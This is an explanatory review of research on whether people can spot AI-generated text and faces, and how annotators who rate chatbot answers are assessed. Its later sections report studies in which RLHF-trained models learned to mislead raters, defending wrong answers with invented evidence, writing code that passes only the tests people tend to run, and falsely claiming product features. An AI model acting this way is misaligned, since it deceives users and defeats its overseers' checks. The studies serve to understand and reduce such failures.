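The commercial detector Pangram made five mistakes on 300 articles, fewer than any single expert but more than the experts' vote. The other detectors did much worse in the last round. GPTZero, also commercial, caught 47% of the disguised articles, and the open-source programs Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught 23% and 7%.

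The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, and grammar or punctuation in 25%. They knew which words the models of the time overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and they noticed tidy, optimistic conclusions. The four weak annotators also looked at vocabulary, but they took any fancy word or a neutral tone as a sign of AI.

Each expert also had favourite clues. Only Expert 1 noticed that the models often reused the same names, although 63% of GPT-4o's articles contained someone named Emily or Sarah. Expert 5 paid attention to whether quotations sounded like speech. People who rely on different clues tend to make different mistakes, which makes their majority vote more accurate.

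### Testing the experts' skill

Luck can't explain these scores. Someone flipping a coin would get 54 or more out of 60 right about once in 20 billion attempts, and Russell and colleagues screened only 15 people, whereas O'Sullivan and Ekman screened thousands to find their lie-detection wizards.

The experts also kept most of their accuracy on fresh articles, averaging 95% in the screening round and 90% in the other four. Some decline was likely because of regression to the mean and because the later rounds were meant to be harder, but most of it came from Expert 3. The screening round was much less useful for ranking the experts. Expert 2 scored highest in it but finished fourth, while Expert 4 only just qualified and then made the fewest mistakes.

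Two experts' skill did not fully carry over to every model. Expert 2, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on a mental list of overused words, wrongly accused 30% of the human authors in the Claude round of using AI. Three other experts who had never used Claude caught at least 97% of its articles. Expert 3 treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. That worked until o1-pro began using them, after which Expert 3 caught five of its 30 ordinary articles and none of the 30 disguised ones. Expert 3 received no feedback and so could not tell that the method had stopped working.

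A developer that had hired only Expert 3 would therefore have had an excellent judge for three rounds and a useless one for the next two. This failure didn't show in the vote because the other four experts could outvote Expert 3. It is less clear how a vote of ordinary readers would have done, but four people who are barely better than chance contribute very little useful information to a vote.

### Talent or exposure

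Russell and colleagues' title attributes the skill to frequent use of ChatGPT for writing. But 11 of the 15 people they screened used language models that way, and only five of the 11 met the standard. The experts' high average scores exclude the other six. Some of the six may have been good judges who were unlucky, since a person who gets 80% of such articles right would fail a five-article test about a quarter of the time.

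Writing for a living wasn't enough to make people good at spotting AI text. Three of the four weak annotators worked as writers or editors but rarely or never used language models. The fourth used them daily, but worked in finance and did not use them for writing. Experience with both writing and language models seems to help, though 15 people are too few to be sure, and their habits weren't randomly assigned.

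In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 254 Czech speakers to receive feedback or no feedback. Each participant compared 17 pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Those who learned after each pair whether they had been right averaged 65.1% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for the rest. Only the feedback group became more accurate during the task. Without feedback, people did worse than chance when they felt most certain.

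How often the Czech participants used AI made no difference in either group. This is only weak evidence against exposure as an explanation, because people who ask a chatbot for facts or recipes have little reason to study its prose. An editor who corrects AI drafts all day gets a kind of feedback, since they know where the drafts came from and can compare them with human work. That kind of exposure could produce much of the experts' skill, but it doesn't explain why six people with similar backgrounds fell short.

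*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that the skill is common among experienced people. Its 19 participants, native speakers of nine languages, were all researchers or students who worked with language models. They were chosen for their background rather than their scores, and their average accuracy was 87.6%. Five people judged the same set of Chinese questions and answers, and all scored 99% or 100%.

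Most of those tests showed a human text and a machine text side by side, which makes the task easier. According to signal detection theory, a judge with no bias has an accuracy of

Φ(d′ ÷ √2) on pairs

Φ(d′ ÷ 2) on single texts

where Φ, the reverse of z, turns a distance on the normal curve back into a share. A score of 87.6% on pairs implies a d′ of about 1.6, and a judge with that d′ would get about 79% of single texts right. Russell and colleagues' experts did better than that on single articles.

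Results also depended on the kind of text. Accuracy was 50.1% on single tweets in Arabic dialects and 50.7% on pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Wang and colleagues suggest that tweets are too short to contain many clues, and that models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data include so much of it.

### Why a review of 30 studies found almost no skill

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on whether people can recognise AI-generated text, images and voices. Seventeen studies, with 2,285 participants, reported no convincing evidence that people did better than chance, while six, with 916 participants, reported that people did. People had the most trouble with text, for which only two of the 24 results were clearly above 50%.

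Ramos's findings are averages, so they don't contradict the results for experienced users. Most of the 30 studies reported only a combined result for all participants, in which one excellent judge among fifty poor ones would not show up. Ramos also searched only one database and warns that it may miss research from fast-moving areas of computer science. The 30 studies do not include Russell and colleagues' experiment.

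Even if Ramos had included the five experts, their result would not have counted as clearly above chance. They averaged 91% over 1,500 judgments, but Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of judges, regardless of how many texts each had read. With five judges, the interval would extend down to about 47%. For the same reason, two people who correctly identified 97% and 99% of the AI-written application essays for a physical therapy course did not count as clearly above chance. The method is reasonable for estimating how well people in general would do, but it can't detect a few exceptional individuals.

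Other recent work on ordinary readers is consistent with Ramos's findings. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites an experiment by Richter and Larsson in which people recognised 67% of human texts but as few as 32% of AI texts. In the worst case, they labelled about a third of both kinds "AI", so they could not tell them apart.

There is less evidence about exceptional judges in other genres. Before the main experiment, Russell and colleagues gave their first five annotators stories from Reddit. The annotator later called Expert 1 caught 97% of the AI-written ones, while the other four averaged 62.5%. But many of the human stories contained capitals, abbreviations and crude language that the models did not imitate, so this was probably an easier test.

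The experts were tested on models no newer than o1-pro, released in December 2024, and there seems to be no similar test of experienced editors on 2026 models. Zhao and colleagues' participants judged GPT-5's answers, but they were not selected for skill or experience with AI prose.

### Software that does the same job

Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the experts' guidebook. In its best configuration, GPT-4o caught 78% of the AI articles overall but only 3% of the disguised ones, which suggests that the human experts would be hard to replace.

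Less than two years later, general-purpose models do this well without a guidebook. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested them on about 36,000 documents in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written ones and wrongly flagged one human author in 9,687. A newer version of Pangram also identified 97% and wrongly flagged no human authors. The team includes Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, and an employee of the company that makes Pangram.

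Human experts cost far more than models. Russell and colleagues paid $2.82 per judgment including bonuses, so a vote of five experts costs about $14 per article, or $14,000 per thousand articles. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was about as accurate as Gemini 4 Carbon, costs $27 per thousand. Both human experts and these models can explain their verdicts.

### Machine-written and misleading are different things

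Even a perfect judge of authorship might not help a developer check its own model for deception. The developer already knows that a machine wrote every output, and the judge would label them all "AI" without distinguishing the honest ones from the deceptive ones.

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked separately whether a person or a machine wrote each news item and whether the item was legitimate or fake because, as they point out, a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation. People also write fake news. The 1,054 participants could not tell human writing from machine writing, but this is weak evidence because machines had written about 98% of the items. Only around 46 of the 2,318 judgments can have been about human writing.

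The experts' clues were mostly about style. Only 7% of their explanations mentioned factual accuracy, which Russell and colleagues did not study. One expert did catch a factual error in an article, which gave "quad axel" as another name for a skater's backflip. But style clues such as the word "crucial" or a character called Emily are just as likely to appear in a true account as in a false one.

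The only article the experts misjudged by vote was about a telescope that might find a hidden planet. o1-pro wrote it and quoted several real astronomers by name. The instructions had asked for quotations from experts without supplying any, so the model presumably made them up. Three of the five experts thought a human had written the article because they found too little wrong with its vocabulary and sentences. A reader with no skill at recognizing AI prose could have exposed the quotations by searching for them or writing to the astronomers.

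Authorship is also more complicated than "human" or "AI." Desai and colleagues separate the person or machine that wrote the prose from the one that supplied the ideas. An honest report may read like AI writing because someone asked a model to polish it. A judge who looks only at style will find nothing suspicious in a model's invented story if a person has retold it in their own words.

Recognising AI-written text helps expose fake customer reviews and accounts that pretend to be people. For catching other deceptive outputs, it may be more useful to know how people learn this skill. A developer could show its annotators many outputs, some of them misleading, and tell them after each judgement whether they were right. It would need to know in advance which outputs were misleading, and it should expect what the annotators learn to go out of date, as Expert 3's method did when a new model came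 out.

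## People who can spot AI-generated faces

Russell and colleagues chose their experts by testing them on AI writing, whereas research on fake faces has often started with people who have a related skill. Super-recognisers are exceptionally good at remembering faces and judging whether two photographs show the same person, and some police forces recruit them for this ability. To qualify as super-recognisers, people have to do well on several long tests. One of these, the extended Cambridge Face Memory Test, has 102 questions in which people pick out faces they have studied, now shown in different lighting or from a different angle.

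Skill at recognising faces wouldn't obviously help someone spot fakes, because recognising a person means telling one face from another, and people can also do that with AI-generated faces.

### Super-recognisers with and without training

In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested 283 super-recognisers, who had scored at least two standard deviations above average on three face tests, and 381 people of typical ability. The AI-generated faces came from StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network from 2021. In this kind of program, one neural network learns to make faces that fool a second network, which is trained to tell them from photographs.

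In the single-image task, people saw 80 real and 80 fake faces one at a time and judged each "real" or "not real". Untrained super-recognisers identified 41% of the fakes, and typical viewers 31%. Both groups leaned towards answering "real", which lowers the share of fakes caught, but they also couldn't reliably tell fake faces from real ones. The super-recognisers' sensitivity (d′) was 0.02, so they called real faces fake about as often as they did the fakes. The typical viewers' d′ was −0.49, which implies that they called almost half of the real faces fake. They judged AI-generated faces to be real more often than photographs of actual people, an effect psychologists call AI hyperrealism.

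Like the interrogators who took GPT-4.5 for the human, these viewers noticed some difference but misread it. Reversing every answer the typical viewers gave would have raised their accuracy to about 58%, higher than that of the super-recognisers.

Gray and colleagues then gave new participants about five minutes of training. The participants looked at six fake faces with visible flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. Next they judged ten faces and were told after each one whether they were right. Then they looked at the flaws again.

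Other participants did a paired task, with or without the same training. They saw a real face and a fake one side by side and had to pick the fake, so a tendency to answer "real" could not affect their scores.

| Task and measure | Super-recognisers | Typical viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Single faces, untrained: fakes called fake | 41% | 31% |
| Single faces, trained: fakes called fake | 64% | 51% |
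| Single faces, untrained: d′ | 0.02 | −0.49 |
| Single faces, trained: d′ | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Pairs, untrained: correct choices | 54% | 42% |
| Pairs, trained: correct choices | 64% | 48% |

(The paper prints −0.066 for the trained typical viewers' d′ on single faces, but its hit rate and significance tests fit +0.066.)

Training helped both groups by similar amounts. On single faces, d′ was 0.71 higher in trained super-recognisers than in untrained ones, and 0.56 higher in trained typical viewers than in untrained ones. The difference between these gains could easily be due to chance. Training undid the hyperrealism effect in typical viewers, but this only brought them up to the level of guessing. Seeing a real face next to the fake helped less than expected. With a d′ of 0.74 on single faces, the trained super-recognisers should have got about 70% of pairs right, but they got 64%.

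Super-recognisers and other people improved by similar amounts after a lesson on flaws such as crooked teeth and odd hairlines. If super-recognisers had already been noticing these flaws, the lesson should have helped them less than it helped other people. Gray and colleagues conclude that super-recognisers rely on something else about the face.

Extra effort seems unlikely to explain the super-recognisers' advantage among untrained viewers. A second control group, unpaid volunteers from the same database as the super-recognisers, took as long over each face as they did but did no better than the faster, paid viewers. The experiments with training had no such group. In those, the super-recognisers spent 4.3 seconds on each single face, compared with 3.0 for typical viewers. Typical viewers who took longer tended to do better, so effort could explain some of the gap after training.

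### Faces that are too average

Dunn, White and colleagues (2026) propose a candidate for the other cue in *Too good to be true*. They tested 36 super-recognisers and 89 motivated volunteers whose face recognition was above average but not exceptional. According to Dolan (2026), in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, everyone judged 200 faces of white men and women, half of them fake. The researchers had removed images with obvious flaws. Super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the volunteers 50.7%.

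Super-recognisers scored about 7 points higher than a comparison group who were keen and fairly good with faces. Their lead over a typical sample was about twice as large, at 15 points, which implies that the typical sample scored around 42%.

The cue is that the fake faces are unusually average. Psychologists picture faces as points in a "face-space", with the most typical face at the centre and distinctive ones further out. Dunn and colleagues placed the 200 faces in such a space using neural networks trained to identify people, and the fakes clustered nearer the centre. The closer a face was to the centre, the more likely super-recognisers were to call it fake. The volunteers showed no such pattern. Dolan reports that they instead tended to assume older-looking faces were real.

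This is a correlation, and super-recognisers might be responding to something that usually accompanies averageness, such as symmetry. It fits Gray and colleagues' finding that super-recognisers weren't relying on flaws. Super-recognisers also had some sense of when they were right, since their more confident answers were more accurate, which wasn't true of the volunteers. Pooling the answers of eight super-recognisers improved on their individual accuracy. Pooling the volunteers' answers didn't help, because voting improves accuracy only when the voters are better than chance.

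The two groups' scores overlapped a great deal. The 7-point gap is 0.55 standard deviations, so scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 12 points. If both groups followed a normal curve, about 26 of the 89 volunteers did better than the average super-recogniser, as did 18 of the 36 super-recognisers. If 2% of the general population are super-recognisers and everyone else resembles these volunteers, roughly nine in ten of the people who could match an average super-recogniser at this task would not be super-recognisers.

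Gilbert (2026) reports in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* that James Dunn, who led the study, suggests there may be "super-AI-face-detectors" with a talent of their own. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 3.5 percentage points on a 200-face test, and scores varied more than that, so people clearly did differ. But one sitting isn't enough to tell whether the best of them would do as well on another day.

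### A test made for the task

Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025) retested people in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*. In their AI Face Test, people see a real and a fake face side by side for a second and a half and choose which is real. The first version had 75 pairs, and the second kept the best 60. A hundred people repeated the first version after a week, and their two scores correlated at 0.70. Consistency within a single sitting was 0.80.

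A retest reliability of 0.70 is high for a short perceptual test, and slightly above the year-to-year figure of 0.65 that Tetlock and Gardner give for forecasters. On the 60-pair version, people averaged about 65%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If that version is as reliable as the first, the top 2% of scorers would average about 89% on their first attempt and about 81% on their second, which is still far better than most people.

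Part of this stability comes from how Chow and colleagues built the test. They kept pairs that people tended to get right if they did well on the rest of the test. They also used an older StyleGAN, because most people would score too close to chance on newer fakes for differences in ability to show. A random sample of fakes from the internet would probably distinguish less clearly between people's abilities.

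In two studies of 250 people each, Chow and colleagues compared scores on the face test with several other abilities to find out who does well. The best predictor was general object recognition, the ability to tell apart similar-looking things of any kind, which they measured using invented objects called Ziggerins and Greebles. Its correlation with face-test scores was 0.22 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. The correlations for general intelligence (0.08) and experience with AI (−0.03) were not distinguishable from zero. People's confidence that they could recognise AI content was an equally poor predictor.

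Face recognition had a correlation of 0.20 with spotting AI-generated faces, but added no predictive value once object recognition was taken into account. This seems to conflict with Dunn and colleagues' explanation, which attributes the skill to expertise with faces. Both results could be right, because super-recognisers also tend to beat other people on tests that don't involve faces, so their advantage with fakes may come from good vision for detail in general. Settling this would require testing super-recognisers and other people who are equally good at recognising objects on the same fakes.

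A correlation of 0.2 is of little use for hiring judges, as it was with the reasoning tests for forecasters. People in the top 2% for object recognition would average about 69% on the face test, only 5 percentage points above everyone else. Even with measurement error removed, object recognition explained no more than 23% of the differences in skill. A developer looking for people who are good at spotting fake faces should test candidates on that task directly.

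Spotting AI-generated faces might not require people at all. To collect a list of cues, Chow and colleagues gave the 60 pairs of faces to GPT-4o, already an old model by 2026. It got 56 pairs right, or 93%, while people averaged 73% even with unlimited time.

### The right distinction with the wrong label

Viewers who scored below chance may be able to tell the two kinds of face apart without knowing which kind is AI-generated. A conference poster, *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* (Gauthier, 2026), supports this. Gauthier paired faces made by ChatGPT-4o with poor-quality webcam photographs of real people and tested 68 participants in one study and 101 in another. Most participants could tell the two kinds apart well but mistook the AI faces for the real ones.

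The mistake was more common in the second study, where the two faces in each pair matched in race and gender. The faces were the same as before, so the mistake must have depended partly on how they were paired. With fewer differences to look at, people probably paid more attention to how polished the AI face was and took that as a sign of a real person. Object recognition ability again predicted who got the labels right, after adjusting for age, gender and intelligence. In the second study, it also predicted who gradually corrected themselves, although nobody told them their scores.

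Telling people the right answers should help a lot if the label is the problem, but training on flaws has had mixed results. Gray and colleagues describe one earlier study in which such training, with feedback after every face, raised accuracy by about 10%, and another in which three kinds of training produced no significant improvement. In a February 2026 press release on Dunn and colleagues' study, Gilbert takes the super-recognisers' limited success as a sign that the skill can't easily be trained.

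In July, a team that included Dunn and two of his co-authors published evidence that training can help people spot AI-generated faces. For *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026), they had 45 people rate about 100 faces on six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. They told participants which faces were fake, but left them to work out how the qualities differed between real and fake faces. In *People can learn to spot AI faces*, Dawel, Mah and colleagues report that people asked to find the one fake among three new faces were right 40% of the time before training and 80% afterwards. Everyone improved, and several came close to 100%. A team in Canada got equally strong results, and the training worked as well online.

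Guessing would give 33% on a choice among three, so these percentages aren't comparable with those for single faces or pairs. Measured as d′, performance rose from about 0.2 to about 1.65. Gray and colleagues' trained super-recognisers reached 0.74 on fakes from the same generator, StyleGAN3. Dawel and colleagues' participants started slightly better than chance, unlike Gray's typical viewers, so the faces they saw may have been easier. Even so, about an hour of practice seems to have helped ordinary people more than a rare talent and five minutes of advice helped super-recognisers.

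People still differ in accuracy after training. If some reach nearly 100% while the average is 80%, a developer could gain by selecting the best performers after training, though a test given beforehand might pick different people. Nobody yet knows how long the improvement from training lasts.

### When the generator changes

Dunn and colleagues used fake faces from StyleGAN2, while Gray and colleagues used its successor, StyleGAN3. Super-recognisers outperformed other people in both studies. They did better than chance on the StyleGAN2 faces but, without training, not on the StyleGAN3 faces. Gray and colleagues attribute the decline to more realistic images, though the two studies also differed in other ways. If that explanation is right, a single update removed nearly all the practical value of super-recognisers' advantage over other people.

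People who spot fakes by their average look could be misled by a different type of generator. Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, which used fakes made this way, people rated the real faces as less distinctive than the fakes. Anyone who treated an average-looking face as suspicious would have mistaken real faces for fakes. The generator may not be the only reason for the different result, because this study used faces of several ethnicities, while the original work on hyperrealism used only white faces.

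The results on super-recognisers, the 0.70 retest correlation and the success of the new training all come from tests using StyleGAN faces. Chow and colleagues don't necessarily expect their findings to hold for newer generators, and Dawel and colleagues say the clues may change. Dawel and colleagues think they could adapt their training by replacing the example faces, but they have not tested this.

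A company that relies on people to spot fake portraits would therefore have to retest and perhaps retrain them whenever a new generator became popular. The test material is easy to produce, since anyone can generate a few hundred new fakes.

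## Annotators who rate AI answers

Researchers who test people on fake faces know which faces are fake, but a developer often pays people to rate a chatbot's answers partly because it doesn't know which ones are misleading. It therefore has to assess its raters in other ways, usually by how often they agree with one another.

An annotator typically sees a user's request and one or more answers from a model. They may score an answer, mark it for problems such as invented facts, or rank several answers from best to worst. For InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each request. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained InstructGPT to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If a certain kind of answer consistently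 fools annotators, the model can learn to give more answers of that kind.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters each label the same 100 answers "misleading" or "fine".

| | Rater B: misleading | Rater B: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: misleading | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater A: fine | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers. But each of them calls 90% of answers fine, so they would often agree even if they handed out their labels at random. Both would say "fine" 81% of the time and "misleading" 1% of the time, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, measures how far raters exceed that:

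kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can be much lower than the percentage agreement. Asad and colleagues had AI models label responses, and the lowest agreement between any two models was 70%, a kappa of 0.39, while the highest was 90%, a kappa of 0.80.

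Good raters can have a low kappa if few of the answers are misleading. Suppose two raters each have a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If half the answers are misleading, their kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are, it falls to 0.25, although both raters are as good as before. Kappas from different sets of answers are therefore hard to compare.

A high kappa doesn't show that the raters are right, either. Suppose 20 of the 100 answers are misleading, ten of them crudely and ten in polished prose. Two raters both flag only the crude ones. Their kappa is 1, although each has missed half of the misleading answers. A third rater who flags all 20 and nothing else agrees with each of them on only 90 answers, for a kappa of about 0.62. A developer that dismissed the rater who agreed least with the others would lose the only one who caught all the misleading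 answers.

### Finding good raters without an answer key

Agreement can reveal more when at least three people label the same items. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing any right answers. They applied it to anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients. It works like this:

1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
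2. Compare each rater's labels with those guesses to estimate how often that rater is wrong.
3. Work out the probable labels again, giving more weight to raters with lower estimated error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The full method estimates a separate error rate for each type of item, so it can distinguish a suspicious rater from a trusting one. A simpler version assumes that each rater is as accurate on misleading answers as on the rest. Suppose, for example, that three raters judge 100 answers, half of them misleading. All three agree on 45 answers. Rater A disagrees with the other two on 13, B on 21 and C on 21.

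Measured against the majority vote, A is right 87% of the time, and B and C are each right 79% of the time. A rater's weight is the logarithm of accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy), so A's weight is 1.90 and B and C each have a weight of 1.32. B and C together still outweigh A, but not by much.

| Who disagrees | Answers | Chance that A is right, first reweighting | Chance that A is right, final estimate |
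|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 | 99% | 98% |
| A | 13 | 32% | 62% |
| B | 21 | 87% | 90% |
| C | 21 | 87% | 90% |

The new probabilities lower the estimates for B and C, which gives A's label more influence in the next round. On the seventh reweighting, A's label starts to outweigh the other two combined. The accuracies settle at 90% for A and 70% for B and C. Raters with those accuracies and unrelated mistakes would produce these 100 answers on average, so the method has found the best rater without an answer key.

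A agrees with B on 66 answers and with C on 66, but B and C agree on only 58. If their mistakes are unrelated, this most likely means that A is more accurate than B and C, because the truth is the only thing that makes their labels similar.

That assumption is also the method's main weakness. Suppose A labels all 100 answers correctly, while B and C both accept the same 25 polished but misleading ones and get everything else right. B and C agree on every answer, and A disagrees with them on 25, so the method rates B and C as perfect and A as 75% accurate. Collecting more similar answers doesn't help, because B and C would keep making the same mistakes. The method also needs most raters to be better than chance, because it can't otherwise determine which of the two labels is which.

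### Strict raters and skilled raters

Much recent work on raters concerns how strict they are. It uses Rasch models, which educational researchers developed for analysing tests, in a version that allows for differences between examiners. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one to scores from one to five that people and AI models gave to summaries. For two neighbouring scores,

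log(chance of the higher score ÷ chance of the lower) = quality − severity − dimension − threshold

The model has a quality term for each summary and a severity term for each rater. The dimension term accounts for some aspects of a summary being harder to score well on than others, and the threshold term accounts for some steps on the scale being harder to reach. If a rater of average severity would be equally likely to give a summary a three or a four, a rater one unit stricter would choose the four over the three 27% of the time.

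Correcting for severity is useful when different people rate different answers, because an answer shouldn't score lower just because its rater was strict. But severity is a form of response bias, and the formula has no term for discrimination, which is how well a rater tells good summaries from bad ones. Someone who scored at random could have average severity, and only the poor fit between their scores and the model's predictions would reveal the problem.

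Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the same kind of model to hate-speech ratings by nine language models. The language models differed systematically from human raters in how severely they rated and in how much their ratings depended on which group a comment was about. Sachdeva and Boudol argue that standard evaluations would largely hide these differences. Researchers are also starting to correct for rater effects in human labels of AI outputs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay graders, cites a 2026 paper on this by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish.

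### Cheap crowds, experts and screening tests

In *Cheap and Fast – But Is It Good?*, Rion Snow and colleagues (2008) tested whether cheap online workers could replace expert annotators. They gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk five language tasks, such as rating the emotion in a headline or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For the emotion ratings, four workers on average were needed to match the quality of one expert. Weighting workers' answers by their accuracy on items with known answers improved the results further.

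In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Marzena Karpinska and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers to rate short stories for qualities such as coherence. Some stories were by people and others by GPT-2, which wrote noticeably worse. The teachers rated the human stories higher, but the workers did not, even those who had passed strict qualification filters. The workers did better when they saw a human story and a machine story together.

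The tasks probably explain the difference. Most people can tell whether a headline is sad, and their occasional mistakes cancel out. Someone has to read a story closely to notice that it doesn't make sense, and adding more people who skim it won't help much. Catching a misleading answer is usually more like checking the story than rating the headline.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI screened the annotators for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive material, ranked answers and wrote some of their own, and OpenAI preferred those whose flags and rankings agreed with its researchers' at least 75% of the time.

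The contractors who passed the screening test agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, while a separate group who had not taken it agreed on 77.3%. Screening may still have improved the ratings in ways that agreement doesn't measure. The test also favoured people who thought like the researchers. That makes sense if the aim is to apply the researchers' standards, but it could exclude someone who notices what the researchers miss.

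### Training on approval

RLHF rewards a model for exploiting whatever its raters overlook. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models learn to do this in ordinary training, where nobody intends to make them deceptive.

Wen and colleagues used RLHF to further train small models, of about seven billion parameters, on two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. For reading, they tried one reward model that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments and another that imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot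 study had found that people checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

Thirty-five people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, rated answers for the reading task, and ten computing and engineering students rated the programs. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Nobody told them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

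| Task and reward | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after RLHF | Raters' overall error rate, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | up 18.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Raters' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, although the models were hardly more often correct. With the first reward, the share of wrong answers that raters caught fell from 59% to 35%. Their overall error rate rose above 50%, which is worse than random guessing. They also became more confident in some of their mistakes.

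After RLHF, the reading model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the tests people tended to write but failed others. A technique that had used a model's internal activity to detect deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly did no better than chance on these models.

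Wen and colleagues report that in the programming task, raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program was correct, and two raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the correlation between two raters would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Raters probably shared mistakes because they checked programs in similar ways, since their verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the simple tests. Anyone who assumed that the mistakes were unrelated, as Dawid and Skene's method does, would infer from the 0.63 that each rater's verdicts had a correlation of 0.79 with the truth.

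The short time limit qualifies these results. Reading 3,800 words at an ordinary pace takes about 15 minutes, so most raters can only have searched the passage for relevant parts. They might have caught much more with an hour. The main results are also averages over raters, so they don't show whether a few people stayed accurate while the rest got worse.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect in models trained to satisfy shoppers. The models recommended products using information that the shopper couldn't see. When a model had no information on whether the cheapest product had the feature a shopper wanted, it claimed that the product had it 21% of the time before RLHF and 85% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 12% to 68%. Questions that probed the model's own estimates suggested that it had become less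 likely to report the facts, rather than less accurate about them. These models were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and the size of the effect may be quite different in the much larger models of 2026.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests that developers could reduce the problem if they knew which raters were strict. The experiment labels the training material with how strict the evaluator is, then asks the finished model to answer as if for a strict one. This reduced the rate at which the model wrongly agreed from 47.9% to 21.6% on average, though three of the nine training runs failed to improve. Shuffling the labels eliminated the benefit, so the technique depends on having some way to tell strict evaluators from lenient ones.

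### Asking people to label deception

Wen and colleagues asked raters to decide whether an answer was correct. Three recent studies asked people to judge qualities that are harder to define, such as whether an answer was deceptive, evasive or credible.

| Study | People who gave labels | Agreement between them | Lasting differences between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and colleagues | 22 students | Not reported | Not reported |
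| *Plausibility as Failure* | 3 evaluators and 2 analysts | No coefficient; often split on difficult answers | One person often noticed bias and inconsistency, but took no separate test of skill |
| Liang and colleagues | 1,200 online participants | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18 | Not measurable, because each person judged one scenario |

Asad and colleagues compared the students' majority label with that of an AI monitor. Their figures imply agreement on about 89% of items and a kappa of about 0.75. This agreement is high, but it excludes items that people labelled "unclear", which were presumably the hardest. The students could also read the model's private reasoning, which an ordinary user wouldn't have seen and which sometimes includes an explicit intention to mislead.

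In a separate task, Asad and colleagues showed annotators pairs of responses that the monitor had flagged as deceptive, and the annotators chose the one more likely to influence their own thinking. Excluding ties, they chose the response that the model had said it could defend more firmly in 37 of 47 cases. Knowing that a study is about deception doesn't necessarily stop people from being swayed by a confident answer.

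Participants in Liang and colleagues' study looked for four kinds of what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, meaning speech that is indifferent to the truth. Ten people judged each combination of scenario and category, and they agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters, was 0.18 for both empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering (using true statements to mislead) and 0.03 for weasel words (vague phrases such as "many experts say"). If alpha is treated as the reliability of one person's label, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the ten people's combined label a reliability of about 0.69 for empty rhetoric but only 0.24 for weasel words.

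Liang and colleagues then showed 300 new participants an AI model's verdicts on such answers, along with its reasons. Between 89% and 96% of participants agreed with the verdicts, depending on the category, and the majority agreed in every case. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the AI's reasoning probably influenced participants. A developer that shows annotators an AI's assessment before they give their own can therefore expect high agreement, but this is not evidence that their ratings have become more accurate.

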